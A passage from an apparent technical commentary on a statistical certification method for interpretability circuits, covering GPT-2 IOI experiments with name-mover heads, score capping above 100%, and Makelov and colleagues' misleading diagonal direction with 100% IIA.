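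The GPT-2 experiment shows that a circuit can qualify for a certificate while leaving out heads that contribute to the task. Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in corrupted runs of the IOI task and measured how much of the original preference for the right name returned. The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% on average and qualified for a 95% certificate after 357 tests. A circuit of only three name movers recovered 96.4% and qualified after 840. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has 26 heads, including those that determine which name the name movers copy. Restoring the name movers also restores the effect of those earlier heads on them, so the score doesn't reveal that the other heads are missing. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides cases where a circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the original model did.

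Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate of the score but can't establish that the score captures the true mechanism. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the misleading diagonal direction has an IIA of 100% when tested as the location of x. In the digit experiment, a network that agreed with the original on every swap qualified for a 90% certificate after 64 tests, and the diagonal would qualify just as quickly.
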